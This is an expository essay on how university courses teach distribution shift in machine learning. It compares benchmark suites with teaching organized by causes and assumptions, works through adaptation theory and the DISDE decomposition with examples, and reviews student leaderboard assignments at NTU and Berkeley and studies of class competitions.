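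Both researchers worked closely with a list of fifteen corruptions and still kept a broad idea of shift, which is evidence against a simple version of the narrowing argument. However, they had chosen the corruptions themselves, while students receive them ready-made. Hendrycks's course also shows how hard it is to give novelty the same weight in assignments. The ML Safety Course has no coding assignment on black swans, perhaps partly because code is easier to mark with a metric, and a metric needs a fixed set of cases.

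### What a list leaves out

New classes are the easiest omission to fix, and OpenOOD already includes them. But its score measures only how well a detector flags them. An ecologist still has to work out whether the flagged animal is new to the region, an escaped pet or a familiar species with mange, and whether it needs its own label. Detectors also miss some novelty because it appears alongside familiar features. According to Dietterich, neural networks detect new classes mostly by the absence of familiar features, so they would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant. By the same reasoning, they would still classify a capuchin carrying a baby howler as a capuchin.

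Goals can change while the photos stay the same. Suppose the park's staff used to want to know which species pass the cameras, and now want to know which animals look sick. Every "bobcat" label is still correct, but it doesn't show whether the animal looks sick. No score in a suite would reveal this problem, because each dataset has a fixed task and metric. A teacher could fairly reply that this is not distribution shift, since Dietterich treats misspecified goals as a separate aspect of robustness, with the example of a self-driving car that takes "as soon as possible" literally and injures pedestrians. Still, students who have never chosen a task or a metric may be slow to notice when the old one no longer fits.

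Benchmark suites also leave out feedback from the model's own use, since their test photos stay the same whatever the model predicts. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues cite the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to market movements, created a feedback loop and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

A slower loop could develop in a park with 100 cameras. Half of them are in woodland, where only foxes live, and half in grassland, where only coyotes live. Equal numbers of animals pass each camera. The classifier recognizes 50% of the foxes and 90% of the coyotes, and labels the rest "empty". Each year the ecologists redistribute the cameras in proportion to the previous year's sightings, which multiplies the ratio of woodland to grassland cameras by 5/9. After three years only about 15 cameras are left in the woodland. The classifier's score,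 measured as the share of passing animals it recognizes, has risen from 70% to 84% because fewer of them are foxes, while the ecologists' knowledge of foxes has got worse.

Hendrycks and Dietterich note that people cope with "novel combinations" of snow, blur and pixelation, but ImageNet-C applies only one corruption at a time. If each of the fifteen corruptions can be absent or present at one of five severities, every photo has 6¹⁵ possible versions, or about 470 billion. The benchmark contains 75 of them. Errors on single corruptions don't determine the error on a combination. An infrared flash may work well on clear nights, and light fog may do little harm by day, but a flash fired into fog can light up the droplets and hide the animal. A teacher could sample combinations at random, but they would still be made from the same fifteen corruptions.

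### Finite examples and known exams

All teaching material is finite, so the narrowing argument would count against any syllabus if it objected only to limited examples. Critics have to show that benchmark suites do something worse. An arithmetic book contains a few hundred sums, and nobody fears that pupils will think addition consists only of those. A course organized by the causes of shift also has a list, and its students could recite "covariate, label, concept" as mechanically as others recite "snow, frost, fog".

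When a teacher grades students by their score on a public benchmark suite, the students know before they start which kinds of shift they will be tested on. Practising from an arithmetic textbook does little harm by comparison, because the exam contains different sums from those in the book.

Students can exploit the averaging in mean corruption error (mCE) without breaking any rules. Hendrycks and Dietterich allow training on distortions outside ImageNet-C's list, such as uniform noise, but three of the fifteen listed corruptions are also kinds of noise. Suppose a student adds uniform noise to the training photos, and this lowers the corruption error on those three by 30 points each. The mCE then falls by (3 × 30) / 15 = 6 points, which would take a ResNet-50 from 76.7 to 70.7. In Hendrycks and Dietterich's own experiments, switching to networks that process coarse and fine detail together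 lowered the mCE by only about three points. The student would move well up a class leaderboard with no improvement on the other twelve corruptions, such as fog.

The argument therefore applies to scoring students on benchmarks. Narrowing is most likely when students know the list in advance and their score on it decides their grade or rank. *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML* (2018) warns that benchmark numbers, used without care, give "implicit permission to skip the work of measuring anything outside" a single dataset. Showing the same images in a lecture doesn't have this effect, because nobody earns marks from them. Neither does an assignment to explain why a tumour detector failed at one hospital, even if it uses WILDS. Raji and colleagues similarly accept benchmarks as a way to survey a landscape rather than win a contest.

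A teacher could test this version by giving two groups the same datasets. One group would compete on a published list of shifts, and the other on a shift that the teacher reveals only after they submit. The teacher would then ask both groups what might go wrong at a new camera site. If this version is right, the group with the published list should name fewer kinds of change that were not on the list. If both groups gave equally broad answers, the scoring would not be the cause of the narrowing. Reports from real leaderboard assignments are less controlled than this test, but they are still more relevant than the history of research.

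Restricting the argument to scoring also means it applies to few of the sampled courses. Most use suites only as illustrations or reading, and even Montréal's project does not require teams to aim for a better score.

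## The case for organizing teaching by causes and assumptions

A third group of teachers starts by asking what changed between the training data and the data the model is now used on, and what must have stayed the same for the model to work. They introduce datasets afterwards, as practice cases for answering these questions.

Hongseok Namkoong makes this argument about research in the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. In Namkoong's view, benchmarking rests on the unstated assumptions that the goal is a single model that is robust everywhere, and that the inputs change while the right answer for each input does not. For WhyShift, a benchmark of tabular data, Namkoong's group examined 169 pairs of training and target data in which a model lost a lot of accuracy. The main cause in 80% of them was a change in P(Y|X), though this figure can't be applied to photos.

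### Courses that begin with what changed

Hashimoto's course at Stanford, CS329D, is the clearest example. It opens with a taxonomy of shifts and how they arise. Students then study reweighting, the theory of domain adaptation, causality, minimax methods (which train for the worst case within a chosen set of distributions) and data poisoning (in which an attacker tampers with the training data). For the project, each student implements one of the course's methods and tests it on a shift they choose.

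The course's slides, *Covariate and Label Shifts*, give a "litmus test" for each kind of shift. The test for covariate shift is whether one predictor could do well on both the training and test data. The test for concept shift is whether the best predictor has changed, and the test for label shift is whether the best predictor is the same apart from an adjustment for how common each label is.

One example on the slides concerns a model that predicts how long people will live from how much grapefruit they eat. Nobody in the training data takes statins, a type of cholesterol drug, but people in the test data do. Grapefruit interacts with some statins, so the same diet may now go with a different lifespan, and P(Y|X) has changed. If the data had a column for statin use, however, P(Y|X) could stay fixed, and only the inputs would have changed. The kind of shift therefore depends partly on what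 somebody chose to record. (The extra column would not solve the problem by itself, since the model would still have no statin users to learn from.)

Namkoong's course at Columbia, B9145 *Topics in Trustworthy AI*, reuses Hashimoto's slides. It has a session called "Language for Distribution Shifts", followed by one on domain adaptation and then one on invariance, which includes the DomainBed paper. Students therefore learn terms for describing what differs between DomainBed's datasets before they see any scores. These three sessions are a small part of the course, which has eleven, including several on language models.

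*OoD-Bench* (2022) could serve as a model for using datasets as cases. It sorts existing datasets by which of two kinds of shift dominates, and finds that algorithms strong on one kind have limitations on the other. A class could examine DomainBed's results in the same way, asking why, under the oracle rule, IRM beat ERM on Colored MNIST but not on the other datasets.

A seminar at the Technion lists topics that no fixed test set can cover, including decision-dependent shift, where acting on a model's predictions changes the data, and strategic classification, where people change their behaviour to get a better prediction. Dive into Deep Learning illustrates both with a lender who starts using a model that favours applicants in Oxford shoes, because they have repaid their loans more often than applicants in sneakers. Using the model causes the shift, because every applicant soon wears Oxfords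 without becoming more likely to repay.

Oregon State's AI 539 starts from data instead of definitions. Kiri Wagstaff, who taught it in winter 2023, had complained a decade earlier that public datasets left researchers unprepared to formulate new problems. Students apply the course to a dataset of their choice in a project worth half the grade (Wagstaff, 2023). They have sessions on what is missing from their data, whether the data represent the intended use, and which errors matter most before label shift and covariate shift come up in the sixth week.

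A teacher can also try this approach with a single question. In *Dataset Shift*, a lecture in an MIT course on healthcare, Kellis shows a model moving from one hospital to another and asks what kinds of shift this might involve, "and why?" The slide's suggestions include different machines, older or sicker patients, and different treatment practices. A class could discuss these before opening the WILDS tumour data, then check which ones they can detect in it.

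### Why every method needs an assumption

The theoretical argument for this approach is that without some assumption linking the training data to the test data, no method can guarantee anything. Dive into Deep Learning gives a counterexample with cats and dogs, which takes two lines:

World 1: P_test(x) = P_train(x) and P_test(y|x) = P_train(y|x)

World 2: P_test(x) = P_train(x) and P_test(y|x) = 1 − P_train(y|x)

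In world 2, every test photo that counts as a cat in world 1 counts as a dog, and every dog counts as a cat. The labelled training photos and unlabelled test photos are the same in both worlds, so a learner produces the same classifier in both. If that classifier is wrong on 5% of the test photos in world 1, it is wrong on 95% of them in world 2. Every method therefore has an error of at least 50% in at least one of the two worlds.

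Assuming covariate shift rules out world 2, because P(Y|X) then has to stay the same. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, show that this still doesn't guarantee a classifier will work on the test data. In one example, the training inputs are the odd multiples of a small number and all have the label 0, while the test inputs are the even multiples and all have the label 1. No input occurs in both sets, so a single P(Y|X) fits both and covariate shift holds. The two sets are also so finely interleaved that a classifier with a single cut-off can barely distinguish them. Yet a classifier that learns to answer 0 gets almost every test input wrong.

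These are worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation clearly works in practice. When it does, the two domains must be similar in some way that helps, and a student should be able to identify that similarity.

### The adaptation bound, term by term

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give conditions under which learning does succeed. Their bound has the same three terms as the one in Wang and colleagues' survey. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from. For every h in H,

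target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ d + λ

where

d = 2 max | P_source(h ≠ h′) − P_target(h ≠ h′) |, over all pairs h, h′ in H

λ = min [ source error of h + target error of h ], over all h in H

The source error is the error on data like the training data, which can be measured on held-out photos. The distance d is large if two classifiers can agree at the old camera sites and still disagree at the new one. Estimating d requires no labels, only another classifier trained to tell old photos from new ones. The better that classifier does, the larger the distance. If λ is large, we can't expect training on the source alone to produce a good classifier for the target.

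The proof is short enough for a first lecture. Let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their disagreement rate on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

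An example adapted from the 2010 paper shows what the bound explains and how little it guarantees. Suppose a classifier must tell coyotes from foxes by altitude alone, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can use only one cut-off, labelling animals below it "coyote" and animals above it "fox". The training photos are spread evenly over all altitudes. The animals between 0.7 and 0.9 are all foxes, and the rest are all coyotes. The best cut-off is 0.7, with an error of 10%. The new site lies entirely between 0.9 and 1.

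| Animals at the new site | Error with ordinary training | Error after reweighting | Source error + ½ d + λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All coyotes, as in training | 100% | 0% | 10 + 90 + 20 = 120% |
| All foxes | 0% | 100% | 10 + 90 + 10 = 110% |

Reweighting gives all the weight to training photos from above 0.9, which moves the cut-off to 1. That is ideal if P(Y|X) has stayed the same, but disastrous if it has reversed at those altitudes. The learner's data are identical in the two cases, so choosing between the methods requires knowledge of the site or a few labelled photos from it. The bound is above 100% in both rows, so it rules nothing out. Only λ differs between the rows, and computing it requires labels from the target.

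The 2010 paper proves that covariate shift combined with either a small d or a small λ does not guarantee success. If both d and λ are small, success is guaranteed even without assuming covariate shift.

### Splitting an accuracy drop into its causes

A benchmark score shows that a model did worse on one dataset than on another, but the remedy depends on why. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023), the reading for Columbia's session on language, presents a method for finding out, called DISDE. The method compares error rates on the kinds of input that occur in both datasets.

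Suppose 80% of a classifier's training photos were taken by day and 20% at night, and at a new site the shares are reversed. Its error on day photos is 10% in both sets. Its error on night photos rises from 20% in the old set to 40% in the new one, because the new annotators label dim shapes differently. The overall error rises 22 points, from 12% to 34%.

DISDE first constructs a shared distribution, whose density is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the densities of the training and target inputs. Here that gives equal numbers of day and night photos. The drop then splits into three steps:

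- Change the mix from the training data to the shared one but keep the old labelling. The error goes from 12% to 15%, so 3 points come from **harder familiar inputs**.
- Keep the shared mix and switch to the new labelling. The error goes from 15% to 25%, so 10 points come from the **change in P(Y|X)**.
- Change the mix from the shared one to the new site's. The error goes from 25% to 34%, so 9 points come from **inputs that were rare or absent in training**.

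Changed inputs therefore account for 12 of the 22 points, and changed P(Y|X) accounts for the other 10. Real data has far more than two kinds of input, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from target inputs, then give the most weight to examples it can't confidently assign to either group.

A test of this used US census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. A model trained on data from West Virginia was correct for 70% of people there but only 61% in Maryland. The table shows this case and two others, in which the training data contained too many young people.

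| Training data and target | Harder familiar inputs | Changed P(Y\|X) | Rare or absent inputs | Remedy | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia to Maryland | 0.8 points | 6.3 points | 1.4 points | Add education to the inputs | 61% → 70% |
| Only people up to 25, to everyone | 0.2 | 0.0 | 17.2 | Collect data on all ages | 66% → 73% |
| Too many people up to 25, to everyone | 2.0 | 0.3 | 5.2 | Reweight the existing data | 69% → 80% |

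In the Maryland case, about three quarters of the drop comes from changed P(Y|X). Reweighting wouldn't fix this, because it changes how much each West Virginian counts but not whether that person has a job. More data from West Virginia would only give a more precise estimate of a relation that doesn't hold in Maryland. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, and the model had no information on education, so two people with the same recorded features could have quite different chances of having a job. This is the grapefruit problem again, and adding the missing column fixed it. In the under-25s case, by contrast, P(Y|X) is the same, so a new column would not help much. The model instead needs some older people in its training data.

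Cai and colleagues created these shifts themselves, for instance by leaving education out, so they knew what to look for. Another analyst could infer from a large change in P(Y|X) that something was missing, but not that it was education. The division between the two input parts is also a weaker guide than the division between inputs and P(Y|X). In the last row, rare inputs account for the largest part, which suggests collecting more data, but reweighting was enough. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two input parts is somewhat arbitrary.

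The method can also explain a disappointing benchmark result. DANN, which seeks similar features across domains, did no better than ERM on the WILDS satellite images. Cai and colleagues applied DISDE to the networks' features instead of the raw images. With ERM, changed features accounted for 7.4 points of the drop in accuracy, and a changed relation between features and labels accounted for almost none. With DANN, changed features accounted for only 1.7 points, but the changed relation accounted for 5.3. DANN had made the features more similar, as intended, but nearly all of the benefit was lost because the relation between those features and the labels differed between the two periods. A student who saw only the accuracy figures might conclude that DANN had done nothing.

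DISDE needs some labelled target data and some overlap between the two sets of inputs. It also works only for scores that are averages over examples, so it can't directly explain a drop in macro F1 on the camera traps or in worst-region accuracy on the satellite images. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of diagnosis to subgroups. Its method looks for groups on which the model's performance has dropped unacceptably, then for the variables that explain the drop.

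### A taxonomy is also a list

Students can memorize the taxonomy as mechanically as ImageNet-C's corruptions, but only the taxonomy covers every possible change in the joint distribution. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X), any such change must alter at least one of the two factors.

But the taxonomy is complete only because its categories are so broad. The capuchin carrying a baby howler is a change in P(X), but knowing this would not have helped anyone expect it. The CS329D slides call their taxonomy "non-exhaustive" and describe concept shift as often a catch-all that is very difficult to deal with. The factorization also takes X and Y as given, so a student could correctly classify every change in P(X, Y) without noticing that the park's staff now need a different Y. AI 539 is better suited to teaching students to notice this, because it covers problem-specific evaluation and gives them a dataset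 with no metric already chosen.

### Checking assumptions on images

The objection about images is more serious. Reweighting requires the training and test distributions to overlap, and according to the CS329D slides, they may not when inputs are high-dimensional. Almost any modern network can distinguish photos of dogs from sketches of dogs, so the ratio P_test(x) / P_train(x) is zero or infinite nearly everywhere.

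Experts disagree on which assumption suits an ordinary photo. The CS329D slides treat image classification as a natural case of covariate shift, because annotators choose the label by looking at the picture, so P(Y|X) stays fixed as long as the annotators don't change. In a 2023 lecture at CMU, Zachary Lipton and Henry Chai argued that covariate shift implicitly assumes that x causes y, and that "pixels don't cause cats". In their view, the animal causes the picture, so label shift is often the more natural assumption. Both assumptions can hold when every picture has one clear label, but the choice matters for ambiguous pictures, such as a dim shape at dusk.

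In their 2010 paper, Ben-David and colleagues suggest making assumptions "user friendly", so that an expert in the field can judge whether they hold. An ecologist can't estimate the probability density of a photo, but probably does know whether the new site has more foxes and whether its annotators follow the same rules. Labelling a small sample of new photos is a further check. This makes the assumptions open to debate instead of hidden, though it doesn't prove them.

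### How much the theory predicts

Some of the theory gives usable numbers. Suppose a classifier labels 80% of foxes and 10% of coyotes as "fox" on validation photos, and labels 45% of the animals at a new site as "fox". If only the frequencies of the two species have changed, the true share of foxes, q, satisfies

0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.45

so q is 50%. No labels from the new site were necessary. The answer is only as good as the assumption, however. If fog at the new site means that the classifier recognizes just 60% of foxes, the same 45% implies that foxes make up 70% of the animals. Students can try both cases on real photos and see how far off the estimate is.

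The adaptation bound, however, was useless in the altitude example, and reweighting can fail even where its assumptions hold. A slide on importance weighting in an IEMS 402 lecture on distribution shift is headed "Not Working for Over-parameterized Model". A very large network can bring the loss on every training example close to zero, and multiplying those losses by different weights then makes little difference.

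Some of the strongest evidence for this objection comes from Namkoong, who has worked on minimax methods for years. In an analysis of about 10,000 models trained with such methods, the type of model mattered far more than the set of distributions it was trained to withstand. The methods were unreliable even for accuracy in the US state where they did worst, although they are meant to protect against such cases. The worst-case distribution that one method constructed from Californian data did not match any of the target states. Namkoong concludes that researchers chose these sets of distributions largely for mathematical convenience and should first study how real populations differ.

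Theory can also come after the result it explains. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that, under an assumption about how causes produce the data, the best ERM solution is already the kind of invariant predictor that methods such as IRM look for. This may help explain why ERM was so hard to beat in DomainBed, but students running the suite could have seen that result six years earlier.

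Hashimoto's course may also be the one in Donoho's story about students who rejected a statistics paper. Its calendar fits spring 2023, and one of its first readings is a paper from 2000 on reweighting under covariate shift. If it is the same course, starting with causes and assumptions did not persuade those students that the theory was worth learning. A teacher could address their doubts about its relevance to real data by showing the nine-point Maryland drop first and introducing the decomposition when students ask what caused it.

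## What leaderboard assignments reward and what students did

Two university assignments offer some evidence on whether scored work teaches students about distribution shift or only about one test set. Students at National Taiwan University (NTU) had the test images from the start, while students at Berkeley had to prepare for perturbations that the staff kept secret.

### From photos to drawings

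Homework 11 in Hung-yi Lee's machine learning course at NTU is an exercise in domain adaptation. In 2022, students received 5,000 small, labelled colour photos in ten classes and 100,000 unlabelled greyscale drawings of the same classes, and had to classify the drawings. The following year's version, NTU's *Machine Learning HW11* (2023), kept the data and the points but changed the thresholds. The teaching assistants motivate the exercise by noting that real 3D scenes are expensive to label, while simulated ones, such as those in a Grand Theft Auto game, are easy to label, so training on the simulation would be convenient.

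The suggested method is DANN, which tries to make features similar across domains. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. From these numbers, a label predictor names the class, and a domain classifier guesses whether the image was a photo or a drawing. The feature extractor is trained to minimize

label loss − w × domain loss

so it does well when the label predictor is right and the domain classifier is wrong. The weight w sets how much the second aim counts. With w = 0 the extractor learns only from the labelled photos, as in ERM. If w is very large, it may discard details that distinguish the classes.

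Of the ten points, four are for a report, two are for code, and four depend on accuracy. The accuracy points were split across four thresholds, which ranged from 0.44616 to 0.80640 in 2022. Each threshold was worth half a point on a public leaderboard and half a point on a private one.

Thresholds put less pressure on students than a ranking would. In 2023 the third threshold was about 75% and the fourth about 81%, so students with 76% and 80% got the same points. Only the top three could earn a bonus, which was half a point for sharing a short account of their methods.

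Passing a threshold doesn't necessarily take much understanding. According to the 2023 guide, students could reach the first threshold by running the supplied code, and the second by training longer with a suitable w. For the top two, the teaching assistants suggested more advanced methods, but also "Seed", which presumably meant trying different random starting points. A student who finds a lucky seed can get a higher score without learning anything about drawings.

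One learner described passing the 2022 thresholds in a blog post, *李宏毅《机器学习》总结* (a summary of Lee's course). To reach the second threshold, the learner used 1,000 passes through the data and a w of 0.7. To reach the third, the learner changed w during training, as in the original DANN paper. The learner's code also ran an edge-detection filter over the photos to make them look more like the drawings, but the learner left this out of the post as unrelated to the topic. The filter is arguably the most direct use of knowledge about this shift. It suits a target made of line drawings but would be a poor choice for animals that differ mainly in colour.

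Students have no labels for the drawings, so the public leaderboard is the obvious guide for choosing w. Choosing w this way, with the five submissions a day that the 2023 rules allowed, is close to DomainBed's oracle rule. The private leaderboard protects against overfitting to particular images, but its images are also drawings, so a w that suits only drawings would still do well on it.

### A hint about the labels

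In 2022, the hint for the third threshold was that the test set was label-balanced, with 10,000 drawings of each class. Students could use this to raise their scores without making their models better at recognizing drawings.

Suppose there are only two classes, with 10,000 drawings of foxes and 10,000 of coyotes. A classifier correctly labels 9,500 of the foxes but also labels 4,500 of the coyotes "fox", for a total of 14,000 "fox" labels. A student who knows that only 10,000 of the drawings are foxes can change the 4,000 least confident "fox" labels to "coyote". If 3,000 of those changes are right and 1,000 are wrong, accuracy rises from 75% to 85%.

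| | Original cut-off | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Foxes recognized | 95% | 85% |
| Coyotes recognized | 55% | 85% |
| Accuracy where half the animals are foxes | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy where 90% are foxes | 91% | 85% |

Both columns use the same network and features. The student only moved the cut-off to suit the known mix of labels. If the recognition rates stay the same at a site where 90% of the animals are foxes, the adjusted classifier does worse than the original. Forcing an equal split there would be worse still, limiting accuracy to 60%, because at most half of all images could be correctly labelled foxes and another tenth correctly labelled coyotes.

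The adjustment is legitimate, and it is sensible when someone knows the label frequencies. But an ecologist at a new site usually doesn't know them, and may have installed the cameras to find out. The 2023 guide no longer includes the hint, but a teacher who favours starting with assumptions could turn it into a good exercise by asking students when it would fail.

### What the report questions add

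The four report points instead reward students for explaining what the network has learned. Students plot its features early, midway and late in training using t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map, keeping similar items close together where possible. In the first set of plots, colours mark the classes of the photos, and in the second, they mark whether each image is a photo or a drawing. For each set, students have to explain whether the features are good for the task, and why.

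These are good questions because a student can't answer them with an accuracy figure. If photos and drawings form separate clusters, the network still represents them differently, whatever its accuracy. If they overlap but the classes also overlap, w may be too large. The two sets of plots show students both of DANN's aims and how they can conflict.

The plots can't show whether the right classes have been matched. Drawings of dogs could land on top of photos of cats, and the domain plot would still look perfect. In the adaptation bound, the distance d between domains would be small while λ, the best achievable combined error, would be large. Cai and colleagues found a similar problem with DANN on the WILDS satellite images. NTU's students have no labels for the drawings, so they would have to check a few by eye.

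The slides vary in quality. On one, the teaching assistants say the network fails on the second dataset because that dataset has no labels. The same slide also mentions the different distribution, which is the better explanation, since a network can do well on unlabelled photos like those it trained on. A learning curve on another slide shows something subtler, that accuracy on the drawings can keep improving while the model overfits the photos.

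The homework seems to teach adaptation to one known target reasonably well. Students who completed all of it would know how to align photos with drawings and inspect the result, but they would not have had to consider what their adapted network would do with a third kind of image.

### Preparing for unknown perturbations

Students in CS 182 at Berkeley had to build a classifier that would work on both perturbed images and Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photos in 200 classes. Five groups put reports online: *Robust Computer vision*, *Adversarially-Trained Classifier*, *Improving Free Adversarial Training Using Scheduling, Augmentations, and Denoising*, *Robust and Generalizable Computer Vision Classification* and *CS 182 Final Project*.

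The project probably dates from spring 2020. One group used a version of PyTorch released that January and cited a paper from March. The report on free adversarial training may come from a later term, since it doesn't name the course and cites a paper from summer 2020.

Four of the five groups used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make adversarial examples. It changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss:

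x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(f(x), y))

| Report | Perturbations the group had in mind | Transformations it used | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Robust Computer vision* | Natural photos that fool classifiers | Shifts, zooms, shears, missing pixels and patches, mesh overlays | 46% before and 54% after retraining, on a set that was half perturbed |
| *Adversarially-Trained Classifier* | "Unknown perturbations", possibly adversarial | Flips, crops, colour changes, three kinds of noise, FGSM | Accuracy on clean and FGSM images |
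| *Improving Free Adversarial Training* | Mostly geometric changes, also attacks | Rotation, hue and saturation changes, FGSM | At best 48% on geometric changes and 42% on FGSM images, with different models |
| *Robust and Generalizable Computer Vision Classification* | Compression, resizing, cropping and attacks | Flips, greyscale, perspective changes, erased patches, denoising, FGSM | 71.1% on clean images, 60.4% on images blurred by its denoising filter |
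| *CS 182 Final Project* | Changes in orientation, size and so on, also attacks | Flips, rotations, shears, colour changes, greyscale, FGSM | 64.39% on clean images, 77.63% on FGSM images |

The lists are very similar. Most consist of ready-made operations from an image library, plus an attack from a well-known paper. The three kinds of noise in *Adversarially-Trained Classifier* (Gaussian, Poisson and salt-and-pepper) closely match the noise group in ImageNet-C. None of the groups took its own photographs or tested its model on pictures from another collection.

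*Robust Computer vision* went furthest in trying to cover all reasonable natural perturbations. It sorted most of the misclassified photos in the paper that introduced ImageNet-A into three types: objects the model had never seen, objects with a confusing texture over or behind them, and familiar objects at odd angles or partly out of view. For the last two types, the group wrote functions that altered images by random amounts.

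The first type is the difficult one. The students gave the example of a squid shown to a model that has never seen one. They would have loved the model to indicate that it couldn't identify the squid, but called this "slightly out of scope" because they aimed "to improve performance, not allow for elegant failure". They were right if the score is accuracy, because abstaining earns nothing, while a random guess among 200 classes has a 1 in 200 chance of being correct.

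This is the clearest sign in the five reports that a score affected what students worked on. The students had described the problem correctly before deciding not to work on it, so this doesn't show that the score narrowed their understanding.

The group that improved free adversarial training also knew about more kinds of shift than it tested. In their introduction, the students mention lighting, viewing angle, rendition style and geography, and note that no current method helps consistently with all distribution shifts. But they tested only geometric changes and FGSM. They explained that they had expected most of the perturbed images in the test to be geometric transformations and had therefore "heavily focused on those".

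### What their own tests could show

Every group made its own perturbed test images, usually with the same tools it had used for training. The increase from 46% to 54% in *Robust Computer vision* therefore shows that retraining helped with the listed functions, but not that the model got better at the unmodified photos that had prompted the work. The students wrote that this modest result did not make a compelling case for continuing with the method.

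Some of the other results are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear. In *CS 182 Final Project*, accuracy was 13 points higher on adversarial images than on clean ones, even though adversarial images are designed to cause mistakes. The students had created these images by attacking earlier models and had trained the final networks on images from the same adversarial set, so the networks had probably learned these particular attacks. The code published in *Adversarially-Trained Classifier* runs its adversarial check on perturbed training images, so it doesn't measure performance on new images either.

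The group that scored 71.1% on clean images had little support in its own table for concluding that high accuracy was possible even with adversarial examples in the test set. A network trained for five epochs got less than 1% of FGSM images right, and the report gives no FGSM figure for the final ensemble. *Improving Free Adversarial Training* has a similar gap. Its submitted model scored 42% on FGSM images, but the students reported no score for it on geometric changes, the kind they had expected most.

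Two groups learned about distribution shift by investigating a problem. In *CS 182 Final Project*, one of these groups at first blamed low validation accuracy partly on a lack of robustness to adversarial images. The students later learned that the validation images came from the same distribution as the training images. They also found that their own code had accidentally created a shift by applying different transformations to the two sets. Fixing this raised one model's peak accuracy to 50.04%.

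The other discovery came from an extra-credit task that required an explanation instead of a higher score. In *Robust and Generalizable Computer Vision Classification*, students mapped which parts of a picture their network relied on. For a refrigerator, it concentrated on the difference between the top and bottom compartments. The students suspected that the training photos showed too many open refrigerators, and that the network was "cheating" by detecting a change in brightness. This is good reasoning about shift because it predicts a failure on closed refrigerators.

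These reports complicate the narrowing argument. The Berkeley students had no published list of shifts but still prepared for a list of their own, so keeping the test secret may not be enough to make students think more broadly. They may instead have been limited by having only a few weeks, little computing power and a literature that recommended exactly these transformations. Several groups reported running out of time or computing power.

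The evidence is also limited because it comes from five groups that chose to publish their work, and they may have been more enthusiastic or more successful than the rest. No comparison group did a different assignment, and nobody tested the students' understanding of shift before and after the project. The reports record what the groups built and measured, but a student who tested only flips and noise may have understood much more.

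### Research on class competitions

Studies of other class competitions have better designs but address different questions. In the most useful one, *Do data competitions improve learning?*, Polak and Cook (2021) randomly assigned 61 postgraduate students at the University of Melbourne to one of two contests on Kaggle, a website for prediction competitions. One group predicted house prices at auction, a regression problem, and the other classified emails as spam or not. All the students then took an exam that covered both regression and classification.

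For each student and topic, Polak and Cook calculated

performance = % success on that topic's questions / % success in the whole exam

A student with 84% on the regression questions and 70% overall has a regression score of 1.2. Each group's median score was above 1 on the topic of its own contest and higher than on the other topic. By the paper's count, 12 students from the regression contest outperformed on the regression questions, compared with 7 from the classification contest. On the classification questions, 11 from the classification contest outperformed, compared with 3 from the regression contest.

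This is decent evidence that students learn a topic by competing in it. It doesn't show that the leaderboard was responsible, because no group worked on the same data without one. Ordinary homework on house prices might have helped just as much. Results were in the same direction at Monash University, where 34 postgraduates competed and 141 undergraduates did not, but the two groups also differed in other ways.

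Polak and Cook also found that students who submitted more often tended to do better in the contest, but the link between submissions and exam results was weak in every group. This fits the critics' worry that students can climb a leaderboard without understanding the material. However, the number of submissions is a crude measure of effort, since one student may think for a week before submitting and another may change a setting and resubmit every hour.

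The exam results provide no evidence about distribution shift. Polak and Cook recommend that teachers split contest data into training and test sets at random. This is sensible for teaching regression, but by design it removes shift between the two sets. They also suggest asking students for a report or video that explains their model.

Most other accounts measure whether students liked the contest. *Acoustic Scene Classification* (2018) describes a compulsory competition in a graduate pattern recognition course, which students mentioned in 30.4% of positive comments and 16.7% of negative ones. In *Game time* (2018), teachers write that they believed a contest contributed strongly to learning in their statistics course, but they did not measure this. INFORMS's *Kaggle Classroom Competitions* (2020) reports a positive response to Kaggle contests used for a class project and part of a final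 exam.

How much the contest result counts towards the grade varies widely. *Stimulating student engagement with an AI board game tournament* (2023) distinguishes competitive learning, where the learning result depends on the outcome of the contest, from competition-based learning, where it does not. Its own tournament was meant to be competition-based, although the outcome counted for 15% of the grade. In a course taught by Tkalčič, a Kaggle contest made up half the assessment, and 90% of that half was for passing thresholds and 10% for rank. Tkalčič warned students that a model built only on data that gives constant feedback may overfit to the noise in that data.

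Studies of student projects suggest that this warning is necessary. *Identifying Common Errors in Open-Ended Machine Learning Projects* (Skripchuk, Shi and Price, 2022) examined more than 2,500 cells of code from 19 team projects by 63 students. The most common errors included misuse of test data and problems in tuning and in using software libraries. *Common Errors in Machine Learning Projects* (Zimmermann, Allin and Zhang, 2023) analysed 30 final reports from another undergraduate course. It identified data leakage, in which information that should be unavailable gets into training, as one area where teaching could improve. Leaderboards with hidden labels can prevent some of these errors, but not the kind of adaptation to the test domain that NTU's public leaderboard allows.

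*Machine Learning Students Overfit to Overfitting* (2022) collects students' misconceptions about overfitting and generalization, including implementation errors that people mistake for overfitting. The Berkeley group with mismatched transformations made a related mistake when it blamed adversarial robustness for a problem in its own code. The paper offers examples and a framework for explaining them, but it doesn't compare scored and unscored assignments.

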